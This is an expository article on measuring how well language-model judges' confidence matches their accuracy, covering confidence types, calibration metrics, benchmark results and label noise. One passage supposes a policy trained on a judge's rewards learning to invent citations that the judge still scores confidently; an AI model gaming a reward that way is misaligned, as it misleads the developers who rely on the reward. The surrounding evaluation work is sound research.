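# Calibration of language-model judges' confidence in their own verdicts

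## What a judge's confidence is and when it is calibrated

A language-model judge is a language model that receives a task and one or more responses and returns a verdict, such as "A is better" or "this answer is correct". Developers use judges because they have far more responses than people have time to read. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) lists three uses: ranking models against each other, supplying the reward during training, and picking the best of several candidate answers. A judge can also give a confidence with its verdict, a number from 0 to 1 that users read as the probability that the verdict is right. The judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its verdicts are right, so that, for example, about 80% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

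### Judges, reward models and their two tasks

Most judges do one of two tasks. In the pairwise task, the judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In the single-response task, it marks one response right or wrong.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second task. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for taking both. How much does he save? The response being judged applies the discount to $10 instead of $20, so it prices the Hulu and Disney Plus bundle at $8 and gets a saving of $42. The bundle actually costs $16, and the saving is $34. Every line of the working reads smoothly, so a judge that checks only whether it sounds plausible will pass it.

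Some judges reach a verdict less directly. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had some judges score each response separately and counted the higher-scoring response as the winner. Other judges chose from a five-step scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Both formats still yield a verdict that is right or wrong, and the same questions about confidence apply.

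Judges overlap with an older tool, the reward model. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench* (2024), developers usually make one by copying a language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and training it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts another model, the policy, towards responses that the reward model scores higher. A generative reward model keeps the original final layer, so it still produces text. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. In a second version, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, and the reward is the average probability of "Yes" over several checks. Tan and colleagues regard any language-model judge as a generative reward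 model, since its preferences can also serve as a training signal.

### One verdict, three confidences

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of responses to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. Response A explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, in which the cat is in a sense both alive and dead until someone looks. Response B is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong. If a judge picks A, how confident is it in that choice?

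In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) obtained confidence in three ways on similar pairs. The examples below follow their procedures but use invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

- **Token-probability confidence.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a score for every token it could write next. If "A" scores 5 and "B" scores 1 at the point where the verdict goes, the standard conversion of scores to probabilities gives A a share of e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹), or about 0.98. The larger of the two shares is the confidence.
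- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for the chosen response, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation. The judge writes "85", which becomes 0.85.
- **Self-consistency.** The judge answers the same question ten times, with some randomness switched on in the choice of tokens. Seven of the ten runs pick A, so the confidence is 0.7.

The judge, the pair and the verdict are the same, but the confidence is 0.98, 0.85 or 0.70 depending on how it is measured. The 0.98 is the share of the model's probability on the chosen letter just before it outputs that letter, when any reasoning it wrote may already have determined the choice. The 0.85 is a number the model generated as text. The 0.70 is the share of separate runs, perhaps with different reasoning, that end in the same letter.

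Such disagreement is common enough to matter. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared methods on 490 pairs and found that token probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, while the probabilities that the judge wrote on request were more spread out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its stated ones, or the other way round. A claim that a judge is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of confidence. The choice is sometimes limited, because many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026, *VERDI*), and running a judge ten times to estimate its confidence costs roughly ten times as much as running it once.

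The probability a judge gives to a label is its confidence in its verdict only when the verdict is that label. If a generative reward model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03, its verdict is that the answer is wrong, and its confidence in that verdict is 0.97. Judges can also report one when asked for the other. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), the prompt asked for the probability that an action was unsafe, but many judges gave a high number with the verdict "safe", which is contradictory if taken literally. The researchers had to realign the scores with the verdicts before they could compute anything from them.

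### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is a property of a set of verdicts. A single verdict is right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the correct confidence for it. To check that, one needs many verdicts with confidence near 0.8 and can then see whether about four in five were right. A judge is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if its confidence is lower than its accuracy. Tian and colleagues describe overconfidence as pervasive among the judges they tested.

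A judge can pass this check even if its confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to trust. For example, a judge that reports 0.75 confidence in every verdict and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But someone who wants to review the doubtful cases by hand can't use its confidence to find them, because it is the same for every case. A confidence threshold would accept either all of the verdicts or none.

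Suppose a second judge is also right on 75 verdicts out of 100. It assigns a confidence of 0.99 to fifty verdicts and is right on 48 of them. It assigns 0.90 to the other fifty and is right on only 27. This judge is very overconfident, since its average confidence is about 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.75. But its confidence ranks the verdicts well. Of its 25 errors, 23 are in the 0.90 group, so a reviewer who reads only that half will find nearly all of them.

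The second judge has discrimination, which the first lacks. Discrimination is the ability of confidence to rank right verdicts above wrong ones, whatever the absolute level. Calibration can also change while discrimination stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model which raises all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same ranking, so the inflation does not affect a measure of ranking alone.

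The second judge's defect is also easier to repair. An engineer can use verdicts with known outcomes to fit a function that turns 0.99 into 0.96 and 0.90 into 0.54, which calibrates the judge and keeps its ranking intact. This is called recalibration. It can't help the first judge, because a function applied to a constant returns another constant. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar case, in which recalibration shrank the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one benchmark from 0.34 to about 0.04, but confidence ranked the judge's errors no better than chance.

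Accuracy is a third property, separate from both. A judge that is right 95% of the time but always reports 1.0 is slightly overconfident, yet most people would prefer it to a calibrated judge that tosses a coin and always reports 0.5.

All of these checks need verdicts whose correctness somebody already knows, and three public benchmarks supply most of them:

- JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of responses to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where both responses come from the same model and one is objectively correct while the other is subtly wrong.
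- RewardBench contains generally easier pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, covering chat, trickier chat, safety and reasoning.
- RM-Bench pairs a correct response with one that contains a subtle error and writes each in a concise, a detailed and a formatted style, so that a test can set a plain right answer against an elaborate wrong one.

These benchmarks were built in 2024, and the strongest judges can now handle much of what made them difficult. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Miao and colleagues measured GPT-6 at about 93% on both JudgeBench and RewardBench. Cheaper judges still do much worse on JudgeBench than on RewardBench. JEV, a low-cost service that returns label probabilities and no text, scored 92.5% on RewardBench and 78.6% on JudgeBench.

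### Two neighbouring quantities

A judge's confidence is a number for how certain it is of its verdict, which is different from the quality score it gives a response. A judge asked to rate a response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness may give it a 20 with great certainty, because the response is plainly bad, or with very little certainty, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

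Liu and colleagues ran the Schrödinger's cat example through a conventional reward model, which gave the correct response 4.48 and its one-word corruption 4.47. A third response, wrong in the same way but longer, received 4.66. These scores are not probabilities and have no meaning in isolation, but the difference between two of them can be converted into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that Lambert and colleagues give for training reward models on preference pairs. The 0.01 lead in the first pair means a confidence of 0.5025 in the correct verdict. The long wrong response beats the correct one by 0.18, which means a confidence of about 0.54 in a wrong verdict. That margin is small enough that a cautious user would have set the case aside.

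A generative reward model's score serves as both a reward and a measure of confidence. Zhang and colleagues' verifier gave the faulty streaming solution a score of 0.0015, which is a very low reward and also a confidence of 0.9985 in the verdict "wrong". A conventional verifier, which scores a solution without writing out a check, gave the same solution 0.999, indicating near-certainty that the faulty solution was correct.

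A judge's confidence in its verdict also differs from a model's confidence in its own answer to a question. Much research on calibration concerns confidence in one's own answers. *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, trains a model to give both an answer and a percentage that matches the answer's chance of being correct. A judge has to decide whether an existing answer is right. It might have only an even chance of solving a competition problem itself and still be nearly sure that a given solution fails, because line three contains an arithmetic error. It might also solve the problem easily but miss a flaw in a well-written solution by someone else.

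The two abilities are still connected. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the premise that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. But figures for one kind of confidence do not apply to the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that chat-trained models are markedly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user, which is how a judge usually receives answers.

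### What depends on the confidence

In practice, a judge's confidence is used to decide which verdicts to accept without checking. Without a rule for this, users must either accept every verdict or review them all, and reviewing them all defeats the purpose of having a judge. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) propose a rule called selective evaluation, which keeps the judge's verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise returns no verdict. They also propose starting with a cheap judge and passing a case to a stronger one whenever the cheap judge is not confident enough. Li and colleagues test a two-judge version of this scheme. Radharapu and colleagues suggest also using confidence in training, by giving uncertain verdicts less weight in the reward.

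Under a rule like this, a wrong verdict does more harm when the judge's confidence is high, because it goes straight into the leaderboard, the training data or the reward, without the review that might correct a low-confidence verdict.

That difference suggests a way to handle judges' mistakes. Length, polish and false but plausible reasoning can mislead a judge, and it may never be possible to make one immune to every misleading answer. But if a judge's confidence fell whenever an answer misled it, the threshold would catch the error, and the judge could still be safe to use.

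A judge's verdict and its confidence come from the same computation, so whatever makes the verdict wrong may also make the confidence high. Li and colleagues report that their scheme works well when the first judge is "competent but uncertain" but poorly when it is "confidently misled". *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats adversarial robustness and calibration as complementary questions, because a judge's probabilities can become miscalibrated on a new kind of task even when nobody is trying to exploit the judge.

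A judge that is well calibrated on a benchmark may be poorly calibrated on a different mix of cases, because calibration is an average over the cases tested. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts at 0.95 confidence and 950 are correct, so it is calibrated at that level. Suppose also that the 50 errors share a feature, such as an invented citation. A policy trained on rewards from this judge can then be rewarded for inventing citations. As it invents them more often, the judge may continue to report 0.95 even when most of its verdicts are wrong. Whether real judges behave like this, or become less confident as misleading answers grow more common, is an empirical question.

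## Choosing the labels and scores for a calibration test

A calibration test needs two numbers for every verdict: the judge's confidence, and a 1 if the verdict was right or a 0 if it was wrong. Most benchmarks already provide a way to get the second number. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks. The arithmetic is easy, and most of what can go wrong comes from choices the tester makes before starting it.

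### Verdicts, labels and confidences

The tester first decides what counts as a verdict. On a pairwise task, this includes whether the judge may declare a tie, whether it sees each pair in one order or both, and what to do with output that a program can't parse. Judges often favour a response because of its position, so Tan and colleagues run every JudgeBench pair twice, with the order swapped. The judge gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or once with a tie the other time, but not if its choice changes with the order. Li and colleagues take their basic accuracy figures from a single order. They count an unusable output as an error when they compute accuracy but leave it out of the calibration scores, because it has no usable confidence. Both approaches are defensible, but they can give quite different figures for the same judge.

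The safest labels come from a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running code against tests or comparing a final answer with a known one. Even these labels need cleaning. While building JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checker had marked some correct answers wrong because of small formatting differences. They had GPT-4o-mini grade each answer regardless of format and discarded the responses on which it disagreed with the checker. Such labels usually cover only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right option by bad reasoning still counts as correct.

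The tester then runs the judge and records one kind of confidence for each verdict: token-probability, stated or self-consistency. If the test includes recalibration, the tester has to fit it on one set of verdicts and test it on another.

### Four scores for the same 100 verdicts

Suppose a judge returns 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
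| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |

Its accuracy is 0.75 and its average confidence is 0.85. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts n in it:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

With one bin for each level, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.11. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same bins. An overconfident judge's points lie below the diagonal.

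Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the verdicts are binned. Ten bins of width 0.1 are common, but on a two-way choice the larger of the two probabilities can't be less than 0.5, so half of the bins stay empty and the top one may hold most of the verdicts. Opposite errors within a bin also cancel. For example, if a judge gives fifty verdicts at 0.91, all of them right, and fifty at 0.99, of which 45 are right, each group is off by 0.09. But if all the verdicts share a bin, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. Two variants address parts of this problem. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) moves the bin edges to suit the data. Maximum calibration error (MCE) reports only the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which may come from a bin with very few verdicts.

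The Brier score needs no bins. With p for the confidence and y for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

which comes to 0.1975 here. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. What it doesn't reveal is why a score is bad, because it mixes calibration, discrimination and accuracy. The example can be taken apart: 0.1875 is the score of a judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 0.75, miscalibration adds 0.0145, and the ranking of the three groups takes off 0.0045. There is also a trap in comparing papers. Li and colleagues add up the squared errors over all the labels, which on a two-way choice gives exactly twice the figure from the formula above.

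Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a harsher relative of the Brier score:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The log loss is 0.64 in the example. A single wrong verdict with a confidence of 1.0 makes the loss infinite, so testers set a floor on the probability, and the result can then depend heavily on that floor.

AUROC measures discrimination. It compares every right verdict with every wrong one:

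AUROC = P(right verdict has higher confidence) + ½ P(the two are equal)

The example has 75 × 25 = 1,875 such pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 708 of them, and the two are tied in 789. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 1,102.5/1,875, or about 0.59. Ties are common because judges often give the same few round numbers, and without the half credit the AUROC would be 0.38. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it does not measure the level of confidence.

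The Kuiper statistic is another way to measure calibration without bins. The tester sorts the verdicts from the lowest confidence to the highest, keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, and takes the distance between the total's highest and lowest points:

C(k) = (1/N) × the sum of w(y − p) over the first k verdicts, with C(0) = 0

Kuiper = max C(k) − min C(k)

With every weight w equal to 1, the total rises to 0.005 after the ten verdicts at 0.55, falls to −0.010 after the next thirty and ends at −0.100, so the statistic is 0.105. Radharapu and colleagues prefer this statistic to ECE because they consider it more stable. They set each weight equal to the confidence so that gaps near 1.0 count the most. With those weights, the statistic is 0.097. Their formula assumes no two verdicts have the same confidence. When many do, the tester should read the total only at the end of each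 tied group, since the order within the group is arbitrary. Overconfidence at one level can also cancel underconfidence at the next.

The table below compares the judge with two altered versions. One always reports a confidence of 0.75. The other replaces each of the judge's confidences with the accuracy of its bin, so 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.75 becomes 0.70 and 0.55 becomes 0.60.

| Confidence | ECE | Kuiper (w = 1) | Brier | AUROC |
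|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the judge gave it | 0.11 | 0.105 | 0.1975 | 0.59 |
| Always 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of its bin | 0 | 0 | 0.183 | 0.59 |

The constant beats the original judge on three of the four scores, even though it doesn't help find the errors. ECE alone doesn't distinguish the second row from the third. A useful report therefore needs at least accuracy, one measure of calibration and AUROC. The third row has zeros only because the new confidences were tested on the same verdicts they were computed from, and those scores would not be zero on another hundred verdicts.

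### How many verdicts are enough

Small samples inflate ECE because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it in whichever direction they fall. A perfectly calibrated judge that gave 60, 30 and 10 verdicts at the three levels above would get an ECE of about 0.045 on average. The measured 0.11 is well above that, but a measured 0.05 would be little evidence of miscalibration.

A separate interval for each bin shows which bins give evidence of miscalibration. In the top bin, the judge was right on 48 of 60 items, so the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.68 to 0.88. This excludes the judge's confidence of 0.95, so the judge is overconfident there. In the bottom bin, it was right on 6 of 10, and the interval of about 0.31 to 0.83 is too wide to show much about its calibration.

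The bootstrap is the usual way to find a 95% interval for a score computed from all the verdicts, such as ECE or AUROC. It draws a new sample of the same size from the verdicts, with replacement, and recomputes the score. This is repeated a few thousand times, and the interval is the range that covers 95% of the results. Verdicts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so drawing them one by one makes the interval too narrow. Li and colleagues instead draw whole questions, so that both answers to a question, or both orders of a pair, are included or left out together.

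### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

In August 2025, Tian and colleagues published the broadest comparison of the three kinds of confidence. They ran 14 judges on the 350 JudgeBench pairs. They measured stated confidence and self-consistency over ten runs for every judge, and token probabilities for eight of them. The accuracy in the table comes from the runs with stated confidence. All figures are percentages, so an ECE of 39 is 0.39 on the scale used above.

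| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, self-consistency | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77 | 12 | 13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74 | 16 | 18 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 66 | 27 | 18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60 | 31 | 15 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56 | 33 | 42 | 43 |
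| GPT-4o | 50 | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 50 | 36 | 48 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 30 | 14 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27 | 57 | 67 | 66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20 | 74 | 69 | 65 |

The models in the table date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Li and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's accuracy at 89% on the same pairs, and GPT-6 does better still, so the table doesn't show how overconfident current judges are. It does show that 13 of the 14 judges stated nearly the same confidence however often they were right. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For these 13 judges, that sum lies between 82% and 95%, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%.

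No kind of confidence was best for every judge. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than self-consistency for nine judges and a higher ECE for five. The choice of score also matters. When GPT-4o's stated confidence was replaced with self-consistency, its ECE rose only from 39 to 47, but its NLL rose from 1.15 to 7.64, presumably because all ten runs often agreed on the wrong response. With self-consistency, DeepSeek-R1-0528 had an ECE of 7 and an MCE of 70, which suggests that one bin was badly calibrated but contained few verdicts.

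#### Accuracy below a coin toss

Mistral-Nemo scored 20% on a two-way choice, where guessing should be right half the time. Tian and colleagues don't give their scoring rule, but they probably followed JudgeBench's, which requires the judge to choose correctly with the responses in both orders. Under that rule, random guessing scores 25% and always picking the first response scores 0%. Other figures fit this explanation. With a plain prompt, Tan and colleagues' GPT-4o judge scored 50.86% under the two-order rule, and Tian and colleagues report the same figure for GPT-4o in the token-probability runs. Li and colleagues, using one order, got 71.7% for GPT-4.1, well above the 63% in the table. Counting malformed outputs as errors may have lowered some scores further.

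Counting a judge as correct only when it is right in both presentation orders inflates its expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a judge always gives a confidence of 0.70 and is right on 70 of 100 pairs in each order, but right in both orders on only 55. Its confidence matches its accuracy on single verdicts, so it is perfectly calibrated. Under the two-order rule, its accuracy is 0.55 and its ECE is 0.15, because the rule compares its confidence in one verdict with how often both verdicts are right.

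GPT-4.1's average stated confidence in the table is about 89.5%. Compared with the single-order accuracy of 71.7%, the gap would be about 18 points instead of 26, so the scoring may account for about a third of the measured gap. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different prompts, but GPT-4.1 would still be clearly overconfident. A fairer two-order test would average the probability that the judge gives to the same response in both positions, then score the resulting verdict. A judge that gives 0.95 to whichever response comes first would end up with 0.5, which is the right confidence for it.

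#### The TH-Score

Tian and colleagues object that ECE pays no special attention to the confident verdicts that users would accept unchecked. They propose the TH-Score:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage

Accuracy and percentage cover only verdicts whose confidence is within ε of 0 or 100%, and the main experiments set ε to 10 points. The score is positive if those verdicts are right more than half the time, and it grows with their number. For stated confidence, the reported values run from 17.5 down to −11.6. The exact values deserve little weight, because they are about half what the formula gives for the accuracies and percentages printed beside them, and two of the paper's tables swap the models with the top two scores.

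The TH-Score is useful, but it doesn't measure calibration. In the 100-verdict example, 60 verdicts have confidence above 0.9 and 80% of those are right, which gives a score of 21. Recalibration lowers the confidence of all 60 to 0.80, which empties the band and reduces the score to 0, even though the judge's confidence is now accurate. A narrow band also leaves very little data. With ε at 5 points, GPT-4.1's accuracy of 100% was based on four verdicts.

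The paper also tests a way to combine judges, in which one model reads the verdicts, confidences and explanations of the others and gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B-A22B in that role, accuracy rose to 86% and ECE fell to 6, compared with 80% and 11 for a majority vote. The result depended heavily on which model combined the verdicts. GPT-4o stayed at 50% accuracy with an ECE of 44, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 did worse than it had alone.

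### What wrong labels do to the scores

A wrong label turns a right verdict into an apparent error. If a judge's true accuracy in a bin is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true accuracy of 0.99 is measured as 0.89, while a true accuracy of 0.50 doesn't change. Label noise therefore looks like overconfidence, and the distortion is largest for a judge that is confident and right.

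Li and colleagues found a case of this in HaluEval, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a passage of evidence supports an answer. In a 990-item sample, a team member re-examined every item on which GPT-6 or the low-cost judge JEV disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. A language model gave a second reading, and an author settled the cases where the two readings differed. Both judges had disagreed with the label on 26 of the HaluEval items. On 24 of those, the label did not match the evidence, which supported 23 answers labelled as hallucinated and did not support one labelled as supported.

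The team then corrected 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels in the sample and recomputed the scores without changing any verdict or confidence.

| Labels | Judge | Accuracy | Brier (sum over labels) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | JEV | 87.5% | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| Original | GPT-6 | 86.7% | 0.245 | 0.123 |
| Corrected | JEV | 95.8% | 0.062 | 0.017 |
| Corrected | GPT-6 | 98.3% | 0.032 | 0.010 |

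GPT-6 is worse calibrated than JEV under the original labels but better calibrated under the corrected ones. The corrected figures probably make both judges look somewhat better than they are because, apart from a few control items, the team checked only labels that at least one judge had disputed. A wrong label that both judges matched would have stayed in. The new ranking is also based on only ten remaining errors for JEV and four for GPT-6, but the original ranking clearly can't be trusted.

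Some benchmarks have fewer wrong labels than others. The JudgeBench sample had 60 pairs on which GPT-6 matched the label and JEV did not, and the human reviewers agreed with the label on 56 of them. An easy precaution for any test is to re-read the judge's most confident errors before computing any scores, since wrong labels tend to be concentrated among them.

### Easy test sets

A judge that always reports 0.95 confidence has an ECE of 0.02 on a test where it is right 93% of the time, and 0.35 on one where it is right 60% of the time. The low ECE on the first test is therefore weak evidence that the judge would lower its confidence on harder cases.

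Radharapu and colleagues found that the stated confidence of J1-Llama-8B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench but an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 55%, while its average confidence, if it was overconfident throughout, fell by only three or four points. The ECE of the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rose from 0.045 to 0.145. An easy test can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Stated confidence was better calibrated than the trained estimator on RewardBench but worse on JudgeBench.

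When a test pool is mostly easy pairs, a single ECE figure mainly reflects the judge's calibration on those pairs. A tester can guard against this by reporting ECE separately for each source and level of difficulty.

### When people disagree about the right answer

For many pairs, which response is better depends only on people's preferences. On the human-preference part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection of real user prompts, the eight judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested agreed with the human choice only 53% to 67% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from the judges' errors, but some is unavoidable because another person might have chosen differently.

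Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer response A. If "right" means agreeing with one person picked at random, the ideal confidence in A is 0.6. If it means agreeing with the majority, A is right, and a judge that knows this should report a number near 1. Against a random person's choice, a confidence of 0.6 has a better expected Brier score than a confidence of 0.95 (0.24 versus 0.36). Against the majority, 0.95 scores better (0.0025 versus 0.16). A judge that looks overconfident on labels from single annotators may be well calibrated about the majority, so the tester has to specify which definition the test uses. If the tester has several people's choices for each pair, the cleanest option is to compare the judge's probability for A with the share of people who chose it.

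Some pairs have no winner. In Li and colleagues' review, 36 of the 183 final decisions were indecisive, meaning that both options were acceptable, neither was, or the reviewer couldn't tell. A judge ought to report a confidence near 0.5 on these cases, and a calibration test that drops them because they have no label can't show whether it does.

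## Reading confidence from token probabilities

Token-probability confidence starts from the scores, called logits, that the model gives to the possible tokens just before it writes its verdict. The tester keeps only the logits of the allowed verdicts and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. With z(v) for the logit of verdict v, the conversion, called a softmax, is

P(v) = e^z(v) / Σ e^z(u), where the sum runs over all the allowed verdicts u

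and the confidence is the largest P(v).

Commercial services usually return log-probabilities, or "logprobs", for the most likely tokens instead of logits, but both give the same confidence. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.15 and all other tokens a combined 0.25. Dividing the probabilities of A and B by their sum, 0.75, gives 0.80 and 0.20, so the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.80. The logits of A and B differ by ln(0.60/0.15) = ln 4, or about 1.39, and a softmax over them also gives 0.80 and 0.20.

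Dividing by the verdicts' combined probability hides how large that total was. If "A" had a probability of 0.004 and "B" had 0.001, the confidence would still be 0.80, even though the model would almost always have written something else, such as "Both" or the first word of an explanation. Before trusting the ratio, it helps to check the total and to add up the probabilities of each verdict's variants, since many models have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front.

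### When the judge reasons first

The softmax gives the judge's whole probability for A only if the judge writes its verdict straight away. Many judges write out some reasoning first, and a different piece of reasoning might have led to a different verdict. The overall probability of A is therefore a sum over every reasoning trace r that the judge could have written:

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r)

The token probabilities at the end of a single run give only P(A | r), the probability of verdict A given that run's reasoning trace r. Suppose that seven traces in ten end in A and three end in B, each with a probability of 0.999 on the final letter. The overall probability of A is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.70, but every run gives a confidence of 0.999, including those that end in B. This happens because the uncertainty is about where the reasoning will lead, and little of it remains by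 the time the judge writes the verdict.

Averaging P(A | r) over several traces estimates the sum, but requires one run per trace. Zhang and colleagues' verifier does this by averaging the probability of "Yes" over several written checks. The average may still be miscalibrated, because 0.70 is how often the judge would choose A, not how often A is correct. An explanation written after the verdict doesn't make averaging necessary, since it can't change a letter the judge has already written.

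### Keeping the whole distribution

Most users of judges keep only the most likely verdict token, the mode, and discard the other probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the effect of this. They ran GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences. For MT-Bench, they measured accuracy only on the unanimous preferences. Depending on the prompt, the judge either scored responses from 1 to 9, separately or side by side, or chose the better of two responses.

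Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives the other a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. Both modes are 7, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6, so the mean favours the first response. The two distributions also give the judge's confidence in this verdict, which is the probability that a score drawn from the first is higher than one drawn from the second, counting ties as half. The first score is higher with probability 0.64 and equal with probability 0.36, so the confidence is 0.82.

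The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explain much of the difference. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately and without reasoning, the modes tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 72% of those. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35% and 69%. Using the mean instead of the mode raised overall accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama. The Brier score also improved, from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama, though we should expect some improvement because comparing modes can only yield 0, 0.5 or 1.

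Wang and colleagues also compared judging with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. In the scoring tasks, the mean did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The explanation narrowed the distribution, as expected from the sum over traces. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench responses, the average standard deviation of its verdict (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.065 without the explanation and 0.002 with it. For comparison, a two-way choice with a probability of 0.999 has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

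This isn't a general case against reasoning. The experiment used only one trace per judge and didn't test averaging over many. The small models usually needed the explanation when they chose between two responses directly. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The judges were also much weaker than current ones, which can gain a lot from reasoning on hard problems. On the logic puzzles in JudgeBench, Li and colleagues measured 95.9% accuracy for GPT-6 at low reasoning effort and 68.4% for JEV, which writes no reasoning. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, since the models differ, but a user who turns it off to get a more informative confidence could easily lose more in accuracy than they gain.

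### Confidence stuck near 1

Qi and colleagues show that confidence read from token probabilities after a judge has reasoned can reveal little about whether its verdict is correct. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, checked claims one by one against a source and returned an analysis and a yes-or-no verdict in JSON. They used three public benchmarks: SummEval, which asks whether a summary is consistent with a news article, and FEVER and SciFact, which ask whether evidence supports a claim. At least 99.4% of the confidences were above 0.999. The AUROC was 0.37 on SummEval, 0.52 on FEVER and 0.51 on SciFact, so confidence did not help find the errors.

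They link this saturation to the JSON format. But the judge also wrote its analysis before giving its verdict, which would push the final probability towards 1 in any format. They report no test that separates the two causes.

Saturated confidences can still rank verdicts, since 0.99999 is higher than 0.9995. The low AUROCs mean that these small differences had little to do with correctness, or that wrong verdicts tended to get higher confidence. The same model's token probabilities were informative on other tasks. Qi and colleagues also tested seven criteria from a system that checks generated text about job applicants, where AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.995. Some of the highest values rest on very few errors, but the judge made about 50 errors on whether the skills mentioned were relevant, with an AUROC of 0.84. Whether token probabilities are informative after an analysis therefore has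 to be tested for each task.

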